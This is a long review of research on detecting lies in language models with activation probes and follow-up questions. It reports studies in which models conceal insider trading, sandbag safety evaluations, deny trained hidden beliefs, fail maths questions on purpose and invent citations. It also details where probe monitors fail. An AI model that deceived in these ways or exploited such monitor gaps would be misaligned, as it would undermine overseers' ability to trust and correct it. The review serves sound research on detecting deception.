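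However, the question sometimes lowered a probe's best score or meant that the probe could separate true from false only at a later layer. With "Is the following correct?", a probe trained on three-operation equations had an AUROC of only 0.59 on new equations of the same kind. The benefit also varied by model family. In two Gemma models, the question mostly improved transfer to simple facts from counting statements, not from arithmetic. None of the four models had more than about 9 billion parameters.

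No version of the prompt made the probes work on harder statements. One task listed cities and stated how many were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, barely above chance, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained usable information about truth that the first probe missed. Performance fell as soon as a list had three cities, where the model could no longer just check two separate facts.

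Training on more varied data may help with this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. It proposes that a model's truth directions vary in generality, with some working across domains and others in only one. If so, a vector from a handful of ARC questions could be mostly general or mostly specific to school science, and its accuracy on ARC wouldn't show which.

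Work on hallucinations, the false content that models generate without being asked to, also supports asking a question. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) found that suitable prompts made truth-related structure in the activations more distinct and more consistent across domains, and that detectors using those activations generalised better.

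The exact wording of the question seems to matter less than having a question at all. Poulis and colleagues found that differently worded questions about correctness gave closely aligned directions. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that follow-up questions about the model's own answer gave a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and dishonest answers) of 0.82 when they were about lying and 0.79 when they were about honesty or truthfulness. Neither comparison includes "plausibility", which Zou and colleagues used for some benchmarks and which differs more in meaning from the other terms.

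### Misleading hints and the choice of token

A truth detector's output should not change because a user has expressed an opinion. Zou and colleagues tested this by adding a remark in which the user guessed that an answer's truthfulness was low or high, chosen at random, and then asked for the model's own view. They used vectors extracted from prompts without such remarks, and read activations at the last token and at each of the three tokens of "truthfulness".

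The table shows TruthfulQA accuracy without and with the hint. The percentages in brackets are relative losses, so a fall from 50 to 40 counts as 20%. The LAT vectors come from ARC examples.

| What the researchers read | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal rating | 32.2 → 27.3 (15.2%) | 50.3 → 39.5 (21.4%) | 59.2 → 48.2 (18.6%) |
| LAT at the last token | 53.9 → 37.9 (29.7%) | 49.7 → 37.8 (24.0%) | 64.3 → 58.1 (9.6%) |
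| LAT at "truth" | 52.0 → 49.2 (5.5%) | 56.8 → 56.2 (1.1%) | 69.5 → 63.1 (9.3%) |
| LAT at "ful" | 52.4 → 51.8 (1.2%) | 50.6 → 50.6 (0.1%) | 60.4 → 56.6 (6.3%) |
| LAT at "ness" | 43.9 → 43.6 (0.8%) | 44.1 → 39.0 (11.5%) | 61.8 → 49.9 (19.3%) |

In the 13B model, the hint reduced accuracy by 24.0% at the last token but only 1.1% at "truth". The 7B model shows a similar contrast. In the 70B model, however, accuracy fell almost as much at "truth" as at the last token, and twice as much at "ness". On ARC, the 70B model's drop was again larger at "ness" than at the last token (28.6% against 22.5%), but it was smaller at "truth" and "ful".

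Zou and colleagues conclude from these results that hints affect LAT less than they affect verbal ratings. At the last token, their default, this is false for two of the three models on TruthfulQA. The 7B and 13B vectors lost a larger share of their accuracy than the ratings did, and the 13B vector's accuracy fell below the rating's, at 37.8% against 39.5%. The claim holds much better at the concept tokens.

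One plausible explanation is that the model prepares to write "high" or "low" at the last token, so a hint about that word has its greatest effect there. This would not explain the result for "ness" in the 70B model. Even without a hint, "truth" gave higher accuracy than the last token in the two larger models, by 7 points for the 13B model and 5 for the 70B. Anyone using the rating prompt would benefit from testing several positions before choosing the last one.

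### When the falsehood comes earlier in a conversation

In these tests, the rating prompt comes directly after the answer, but a real conversation may move on before anyone checks a claim. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, studied how this affects a probe. They put 5,202 true and false statements into three short conversational formats, each ending with the assistant's true or false statement. They then lengthened each conversation with unrelated small talk so that the statement came earlier. They also made a version of each of the six formats that ended with a fixed request to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. They ran the resulting twelve datasets through two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct.

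Ichmoukhamedov and Martens always recorded the activation at the final token and tested each probe on topics absent from its training data. Probes trained on bare statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the statement, but very poorly on longer ones in which small talk followed it. Training on short conversations instead didn't solve the problem. Presumably, the activation at the final token contains less information about the statement when small talk comes after it.

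The closing request greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations in all three formats. To check whether its content mattered, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens replaced it with a request to count the letters in the conversation. This also helped, but consistently less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending and the rest from asking about truth. The original request slightly reduced transfer between different short formats.

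This favours concept-prompted extraction, which has a built-in closing question, over plain statement reading. It doesn't directly test task-based extraction, which scores each token as the model writes it and needn't wait for the end of the conversation. Before training and testing, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic. A monitor applied to a single conversation has no such average to subtract, so it would need another way to set its threshold. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also use "lie" to mean any falsehood, and they wrote the assistant's replies themselves.

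### How much depends on fitting the direction

A good prompt can still give a poor detector if the last step of LAT picks the wrong direction. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of fitting a direction on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the researchers generated 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, and measured how well each method distinguished passages that contained the concept from passages that didn't. The method Marks and Tegmark favour, which subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other, had a mean AUROC of 0.942. A linear probe trained on labels scored 0.940. LAT scored 0.712, ranging from 0.572 to 0.809 across models and layers, and ordinary PCA scored 0.652.

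*AxBench* tested only LAT's fitting step. It applied PCA to differences between random pairs of activations, without a rating prompt. As in the earlier example where PCA returned the topic direction, nothing amplified the concept of interest. The two best methods had labels and could ignore variation irrelevant to the concept. LAT's low score therefore indicates how much it relies on a good prompt, and it might have scored higher with one.

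The concepts in *AxBench* were also easy to recognise from vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Word counts would barely help distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Egypt" in a balanced set where every country appears in both true and false statements. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how accurate any of these methods would be for truth.

LAT and PCA scored substantially worse on F1 when the researchers added negative examples until only about 1% of passages contained the concept. F1 combines the share of flagged passages that contain the concept with the share of passages containing the concept that the detector flags. This result matters more for practical lie detection, where lies may be rare. A vector that works on a balanced benchmark could produce mostly false alarms when used to monitor ordinary conversations.

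Zou and colleagues also found that logistic regression classified most accurately in their comparison on utility, which used a rating prompt. If labelled examples are available, there seems to be little reason to prefer PCA for detection. A direction's accuracy does not show whether it affects the model's behaviour.

### What a high score leaves open

Accuracy can depend heavily on the layer, which researchers choose using labels. With the benchmark's sample questions, the 13B vector scored 54.2% on TruthfulQA at the layer chosen from those questions and 64.2% at the layer that did best on the test. That ten-point gap is more than twice the vector's advantage over the verbal rating.

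Choosing a layer by its accuracy on simple examples can also lead to the wrong choice. In Poulis and colleagues' study, probes trained on plain statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. At layers 4 to 10, however, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and scored "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. They handled negation only from the middle layers onwards. A researcher who used a few affirmative statements to choose a layer could easily pick one of the early ones.

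*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes probes trained in contexts where the model answered truthfully. When the model had a reason to deceive, the probes at middle layers still gave the correct answer, but those at later layers gave inverted results. Both would score well on questions with known answers if the test included only truthful contexts, so we can't use that accuracy to tell which will keep tracking the truth when the model answers falsely.

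TruthfulQA also supplies the answers that the model rates, so the benchmark can't test whether the rating prompt still works on an answer that the model has just given in order to mislead someone.

An accuracy of 60% or 70% on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret as a score for lie detection. If the model sincerely believes something false, a vector that correctly reflects that belief is marked wrong. The benchmark can therefore underestimate how well a vector measures what the model believes. It also omits the lies that would be the hardest test for the vector.

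The honesty vector's accuracy of over 90% isn't comparable with these figures, since it was for recognising the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for how often the instruction matches actual lying. If the two instructions are equally common, and d is the rate at which the model lies under each, the agreement is

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

If a model lies in 10% of its answers when told to be honest and in 60% when told to deceive, the agreement between instruction and behavior is ½ (0.9 + 0.6), or 75%. A probe that identified the instruction perfectly would then be wrong about lying in a quarter of cases. Every statement in Zou and colleagues' honesty data is true, so if "lying" means stating a falsehood, the agreement is 50%, which is chance.

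No published study appears to have made a fair comparison, which would apply a vector from the rating prompt and a vector from the instruction to be dishonest to the same answers, from the same model, with the same labels. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) partly covers the task-based side by training probes on honest and dishonest instructions and evaluating them on TruthfulQA, in Chinese models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* evaluates the honesty vector and a "Did you lie?" probe on the same test, but it measures how well they handle personas that hold false beliefs rather than how well they pick the correct answer to a question.

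## Detecting deception in scenarios the probe was not trained on

Tests with known answers show whether a vector separates true text from false text, but a lie detector has to work on a model that is misleading someone. The main argument for task-based extraction is that it records activations while the model is being dishonest, so the resulting vector should respond to dishonesty in any setting and on any topic. Researchers can test this by checking whether a vector fitted on short factual statements, with the model instructed to play a dishonest person, also flags a model that conceals a crime or deliberately fails an exam.

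### The honesty vector as a lie detector

Zou and colleagues were the first to try detecting deception in scenarios the probe was not trained on. They already knew that their honesty vector could distinguish the instructions given to the model, but a vector can do that without detecting lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* confirms this with a control experiment that inserted replies containing no answer, so that no reply was more of a lie than any other. The probes could still identify which instruction came before a reply.

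Zou and colleagues therefore tested scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. They plotted the honesty vector's score at every layer of Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model, for the first 40 tokens of two replies. In one, the model admitted to copying homework, and in the other it denied killing someone. The denial produced visibly more dishonest activity. But two replies are too few to estimate an error rate, and these two differ in subject. A vector that responded to violence, or to denials of any kind, could have produced the same contrast.

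They also tested their lie detector, which combines the scores from the middle 20 layers, on a longer scenario. A student with a D- has thrown out the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model first says it would admit to the D-. When the user asks what it would do if it couldn't afford a bad grade, it says it would claim a B+ and adds that this is a lie. The detector correctly responds more strongly to the second reply.

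Zou and colleagues also checked how close the first reply came to being a lie. At the token for the grade, the model gave the honest answer, D, a probability of 39.8%, only slightly higher than C at 37.3%. B had 11.6% and A had 11.3%. They suggest that a model's tendency to lie is a matter of degree, which its final words may not fully reveal. A detector that measured this tendency could be useful for finding models that are likely to lie later. But its false alarms would be hard to count, because one could explain almost any of them as a lie the model nearly told.

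Other alarms in the same conversation are harder to justify because the model is only talking about lying. The detector fires when the model mentions claiming a better grade, and again on the words "raise suspicion". Zou and colleagues report that it also responds to hallucinations, although a model that hallucinates has no evident intention to mislead. This suggests that the vector tracks something broader than dishonesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* cites a 2024 investigation by Levy, which similarly found that classifiers based on the method caught most lies but also fired on much else. Levy thought they mainly separated factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

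Zou and colleagues reported whether instructions work better than rating prompts for immoral and power-seeking inclinations, but not for honesty. Their immorality detector fired on the words "use the gun" in harmless output, and they acknowledge that it may not reliably track intent.

### Error rates for instructed pairs

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues measured the deception detection that Zou and colleagues had only demonstrated. They kept the earlier pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and the simple factual statements, but trained a linear classifier on the activations. To score a new reply, they averaged the classifier's output over the reply's tokens. Later papers call this the Apollo probe.

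The test scenarios had little in common with the training statements. In some, the model conceals insider trading. In others, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging) or plays a character with an incentive to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. These results are much better evidence that the probe detects deception than its ability to recognise the instruction in held-out examples. A probe that detected only the words "honest" and "dishonest" in a prompt would have had few cues in a scenario about stock trading.

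A monitor also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed to set it so that 1% of ordinary replies would raise an alarm, and reported that their probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, rebuilt the probe for *Did you lie?*. Its researchers could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it, rather than 1% of replies as the method was described. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

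The two thresholds can differ when replies vary in length. Suppose 95 of 100 honest replies have 100 tokens each and low scores, and the other five have only 5 tokens each and high scores. The high-scoring tokens make up about 0.3% of the total (25 of 9,525), so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed will fall among the low scores. All five short replies will then exceed it, giving a false-positive rate of 5% instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to fix this would also make the probe miss more lies. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold.

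Even a false-positive rate of 1% is high if lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, a probe that catches 73.2% of lies would find about 73 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in fifteen would be real. With the original figure of 96%, about one in eleven would be real. Reducing false alarms would therefore help much more than catching the remaining lies.

The 1% false positive rate could also be higher in practice, because the researchers set it using answers to ordinary requests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe sometimes fired on honest replies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also cites Parrack and colleagues (2025), who found that such probes often flagged innocuous fiction and role-play. A company whose customers mostly write stories with a chatbot might have far more than 1% of its conversations flagged.

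Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built a dataset of role-plays with an incentive. These examples are more realistic, so a probe trained on them might generalise better than one trained on instructions. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the role-plays using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other scenarios from the same collection. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading test (Confirm), 0.706 on the other (Report) and 0.606 on sandbagging.

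When Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the test scenarios themselves, the AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the deception, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that missed much of that information. This shows that training on realistic examples of deception doesn't guarantee a general detector. The result comes from one layer of a small model, so it doesn't show that instructions are better training data than role-play.

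### How much the choice of instruction matters

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested instructed pairs more widely, on ten datasets of replies that Gemma-2-9B-IT generated itself. Five came from MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then puts pressure on it to say something else. The standard pair, "an honest person" and "a deceptive person", had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Results varied greatly between datasets, as these five show:

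| Dataset | What the deceptive replies involve | Standard pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Trying to convince a user of something | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | Standing by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | Underperforming on a capability test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK known facts | Lying under pressure about general knowledge | 0.374 | 0.697 |

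On MASK known facts, the standard probe tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. When the model answers truthfully, the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports related failures with personas that hold false beliefs and with true answers that break an instruction.

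The instruction pair accounted for most of the variation among the 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The layer explained 2.7% of it, the training facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on the range of options the researchers tried. In Gemma, they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, but they wrote dozens of instruction pairs, some with quite different meanings. A study that included the earliest layers would probably find that the layer mattered more.

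The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, because the results depend heavily on what kind of deception the prompt asks for and very little on what the statements are about. But the same results would occur if the probes detected any change that the wording of the instruction causes in the model, whether or not that change amounts to intent. Telling these two explanations apart requires testing the probes on deception that no one asked for.

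Since the instruction matters so much, a better one might produce a better detector. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery. In the concealment pair, one prompt tells the model to be open about the basis for its claims and the other to hide how it knows things.

They then compared two ways of choosing a probe. In the first, they picked the probe with the best average performance on validation samples from three datasets and used it on every dataset. Its mean AUROC was 0.721, only 0.032 above the standard pair. In the second, they ran all the targeted probes on each dataset and reported the best result for that dataset, which raised the mean to 0.797.

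Nobody can rely on getting 0.797 in practice, because choosing the best probe for a dataset requires knowing which of its replies are lies. Picking the highest score also inflates the figure by chance. Suppose all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.70, and sampling error shifted each measured value independently with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest of the 16 would average about 0.77. The effect is smaller for real probes tested on the same replies, because they share some of their errors. The researchers call the figure a ceiling because it shows how well the available probes could do if someone always knew which to use.

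Luck doesn't explain the whole improvement. The researchers repeatedly split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They then created new test data for each kind of deception by prompting the model, in different words, to deceive in that way. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with 3 by chance. However, the model was asked to deceive in these tests, so a probe may be detecting the request and may miss a model that forges evidence without being asked.

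It's also unclear how many kinds of deception a monitor would need to cover. The scores from the 16 probes fell into four groups, and those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were very similar, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. A few probes might therefore cover most of the taxonomy. But in *Did you lie?*, the UK AI Security Institute trained probes on these more varied pairs, and their median balanced accuracy across models was 0.81, slightly below the 0.84 for the standard training data. Better prompts helped when the researchers knew what to look for, but there's little evidence that they make a better general-purpose detector.

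Probes trained directly on each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the instructed probe's low scores weren't due to a lack of usable information in the activations. This doesn't prove that the model represents deception as such, because a probe trained on a dataset can use any feature that happens to accompany lying in it.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies told under instruction with lies that nobody requested. Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario and a fact, and a user then asked about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt included an instruction to be honest, fabricate an answer or leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario contained an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and a second model judged whether the reply was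 honest.

This is a useful design because every spontaneous prompt contains an incentive, whether the reply turns out honest or deceptive. A probe therefore can't separate the replies just by detecting that the model has a reason to lie. Luikham trained logistic regression probes on each kind of data and tested them on both, with these results at layer 35:

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
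|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

The last row is good evidence for task-based extraction. A probe trained only on instructed deception usually detected deception without an instruction, so it must have learned more than the wording of the prompt. The figure somewhat overstates the probe's performance, because it comes from the best of several combinations of training and test tokens. Luikham trained this probe at the last token of the prompt and applied it to the tokens of the reply.

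The probes trained on instructed examples did much worse when they also had to identify the type of deception. They correctly labelled 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of omissions, compared with 92.5% and 77.1% for probes trained on spontaneous examples. The two settings seem to share enough to separate honest from deceptive replies, but not enough to tell one kind of deception from another.

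Transfer worked better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that has learned to detect them can also detect more obvious ones. Another suggestion is that the judge's imperfect labels kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting. A simpler possible explanation is that a probe can get a perfect score on instructed data just by detecting the instruction, so training doesn't push it to learn anything else.

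The directions themselves clearly overlap but are far from the same. Luikham computed a deception direction for each setting by subtracting average activations, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Over the tokens of the reply, the similarity was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

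Luikham also tried to control the model by steering, which means adding these directions to its activations as it wrote. A judge scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100. Although instructed data had produced the weaker detector, steering with the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 45.9. But for omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect, raising the score from 49.7 to 87.8, compared with 75.5 for the instructed one.

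The best tokens for detection and steering also differed. Directions taken from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, worked best for steering. But a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at that token had a balanced accuracy of 0.530, barely above chance. A direction that steers the model well may therefore be a poor lie detector.

The study covers a single model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, which may not be realistic. In a check of 120 replies, the judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of ratings for fabrication and 82% for omission. It sometimes counted a reply as an omission for leaving out details the user didn't need. The judge's errors matter most for the spontaneous data, where it supplied the labels.

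### Lies that come from training

A model could also learn during training to lie without an instruction or obvious incentive in the conversation. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers prompted and trained lying across six scenarios. According to *Did you lie?*, *Liars' Bench* found that the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings. A second detector, which uses the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, did similarly badly.

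Such failures are hard to interpret because a model trained to say something false may not believe the opposite. One *Liars' Bench* scenario uses models trained to treat the user as male but deny knowing the user's gender. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether this belief affected answers to new questions where gender mattered, and found that the model assumed the user was male 49% of the time. If a model has no stable belief about the user's gender, its denial isn't clearly a lie, and a detector that doesn't flag it isn't necessarily wrong.

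The institute therefore trained 13 models of its own and kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief. One model believed the user was a woman. It used the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The other hidden behaviours included inventing citations and deliberately failing maths questions asked in English.

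On these trained lies, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies in the corresponding original models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold, set on ordinary requests, separated the two poorly. A better threshold would recover some accuracy, but choosing it would require labelled examples of such lies, which nobody has for a model with an unknown secret.

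Another experiment suggests that the training did not cause this drop. The institute gave the prompts describing the gender secret to models without any special training, and the Apollo probe again performed near chance. It seems to detect this kind of denial poorly whether the model was trained or prompted to lie. A probe trained on "Did you lie?" questions did much better on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

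The institute got better results on ordinary prompted lies. Across 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the Apollo probe was more accurate on more capable models. The test used about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. It's unknown whether trained lies also become easier to detect as models improve, because they came from only two closely related base models. The institute concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might be useful alongside other auditing tools.

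Task-based extraction has a mixed record on deception scenarios, but concept-prompted extraction has hardly been tested on them. The institute's four detectors were the Apollo probe, the "Did you lie?" probe, the unrelated questions and a second model that read the first model's reasoning. None of them used a rating prompt, and neither did the studies of instructed pairs, role-play and spontaneous deception.

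### Making probes transfer better

Some of the failures seem to come from narrow training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became fragile when the text changed. Adding training examples in varied styles raised the mean AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. But a new writing style is a much smaller change than a new kind of deception, so a probe that ignores style could still miss sandbagging.

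Another approach is to restrict which parts of the activations a probe can use. Yoo and Skapars used PCA to find the 100 main directions of variation in their role-play data, then searched for small subsets of these on which a role-play probe would transfer well. With 14 or 15 directions on average, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples from the test scenarios, so these scores are again an upper bound on transfer without such examples.

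Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose the directions without those labels. They had a language model compare the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each direction, describe how they differed, and rate how well that difference would apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.881 on the insider-trading test but only 0.662 on sandbagging. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports that probes transfer better when restricted to a set of directions, in this case the main directions of variation among the roles a model can play.

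*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 varied transcripts, far more data than earlier attempts used. It found that the probes transferred well, including to models denying a hidden goal, where *Did you lie?* had found probes weak. *Telling FIBS* also applied its probes to the model's answers to follow-up questions such as "Did you respond truthfully?", so the extra data may not be the only reason for the better transfer.

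## Asking the model whether it lied and reading the activations of its answer

Follow-up questions, such as those Hollinsworth and colleagues used, combine the two extraction methods by asking the model to judge an answer it has just given. Anyone can read its "Yes" or "No", so the activations are only useful if they contain information that isn't in the reply.

### Why a question might expose a lie

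One advantage of asking the model "Did you lie?" is that its one-word answer covers the whole reply, so researchers know which token to read. A probe that instead averages its score over every token of a long reply will dilute the signal from a lie that takes up only a single phrase.

The question may also make the model consider something it had overlooked. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, point out that a model may know in general that a statement is false without considering this as it writes. The model that wrote "Niger" because its earlier words ruled out "Morocco" may be an example. Wang and colleagues suggest that detecting such falsehoods may require asking the model to consider whether the statement is true.

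If the model reconsiders its answer when asked whether it lied, activations recorded after the question reflect its later conclusion, which may differ from what it was computing when it wrote the answer. Wang and colleagues accept this and count a false statement as a lie even if the model was only temporarily confused. Their definition is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, but not for determining whether the model meant to mislead.

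A model asked whether it lied could lie again, because whatever led it to lie, such as an instruction or its training, still applies. Researchers hope that the activations differ when a lying model and an honest model answer "No."

A model can sincerely give a wrong answer about itself. In *Did you lie?*, the UK AI Security Institute asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model often used in this research, 22 questions about its aims and training. The ordinary version of the model falsely confessed four times, including to having a hidden objective. The institute also asked 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours that the model had never been trained to show. It falsely confessed 7 or 8 times per behaviour, while two Qwen models did so at most once. If a model doesn't know the answer to a question about itself, a probe on its reply has little to detect.

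### Training on the "Yes" or "No"

The institute trains its "Did you lie?" probe on lies it instructs the model to tell about where cities are, using only questions that the model answers correctly under neutral wording. Some system prompts tell the model to be honest, some to lie and then confess, and some to lie and then deny it. The institute discards cases where an honest model falsely confesses. Reasoning models may think before they reply, but the institute trains the probe only on the activation of the "Yes" or "No", at a single layer.

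The prompts that tell the model to double down matter most here:

| What the model did | Reply to "Did you lie?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Answered honestly | No | Honest |
| Lied, then confessed | Yes | Lie |
| Lied, then doubled down | No | Lie |

The last row means that a probe can't get a perfect score using the answer word alone, because it also has to distinguish an honest "No" from a dishonest one. The word still helps, since "Yes" always follows a lie. If the model answered "Yes" after half of its lies, a detector that used only the word would catch that half with no false alarms, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

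The model's written reply is a useful baseline for the probe's median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the institute's trivia test. Half of the lying prompts in that test also tell the model to keep up the lie when challenged. If models kept up those lies, confessed to all the others and never confessed falsely, their replies would score 0.75. The real figure could be lower. The institute compared the probe with three other detectors but not with the model's written reply, so the comparison doesn't show how much the activations added.

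The probe could also learn to detect the instruction to lie, since every lie in its training data follows one. This may partly explain why its AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B was only 0.328 when *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested it on true and false answers given under the same persona.

### Results across models and on trained lies

All four of the institute's detectors, including the Apollo probe, tended to be more accurate on more capable models. The institute measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and a detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the four detectors.

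The "Did you lie?" probe departed most from the trend. Its balanced accuracy was 0.93 on both Qwen 3.5 27B and GLM 4.7, but only 0.68 on Gemma 4 31B and 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the highest-rated model on the index. The Apollo probe, which reads the original answer without a follow-up question, scored 0.95 on Gemma and 0.84 on Kimi. Across the 32 models in the institute's table, the Apollo probe did better on 22, the "Did you lie?" probe did better on 8, and they tied on 2. Asking the model about its answer did not improve detection of ordinary prompted lies overall.

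For lies that come from training, the institute first had to show that its 13 models believed the opposite of what they said. It made each model by writing a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour, collecting the original model's replies under that prompt, having another model edit them lightly, and training the original model on the edited replies without the prompt. The training text included reasoning about the hidden behaviour, so a model could have learned to repeat that reasoning without holding the belief.

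The institute tested whether the beliefs were stable by giving the models new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. The models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% on Qwen 3.6 27B. The models that deliberately failed maths questions reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, some disguised as word puzzles. This is reasonable evidence of a stable belief, though it is weaker for gender.

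The institute acknowledges a circularity in the test. Proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can expose, in this case by reading the model's reasoning. A second model that judged lies from that reasoning had the best balanced accuracy, 0.82, but it was favoured because the examples were selected using the same reasoning.

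The other three detectors did much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones. The table shows medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe has the highest balanced accuracy of the three, and the institute concludes that it retains the most signal. But its AUROC is the same as the Apollo probe's, so the two rank trained lies against honest answers equally well. Its advantage over the Apollo probe comes from the threshold, which the institute set on ordinary replies and which transferred better for the "Did you lie?" probe. This matters for a working monitor, but it isn't evidence that the question brings out more information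 about the lie.

On the prompted version of the gender secret, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, against 0.68 for the Apollo probe, which is better evidence for asking the question. The institute therefore attributes the probe's failure on the trained version to the training. The training may have taught the models to deny the secret when asked directly, and "Did you lie?" is a similar kind of question.

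### Probes built from a single question

In 2024, a team at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which describes a method that uses no examples of lying. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as write insecure code. The team took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", filled in "no" and then "yes" as the model's reply, and subtracted the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no". The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger harmful behaviour from safe ones surprisingly well.

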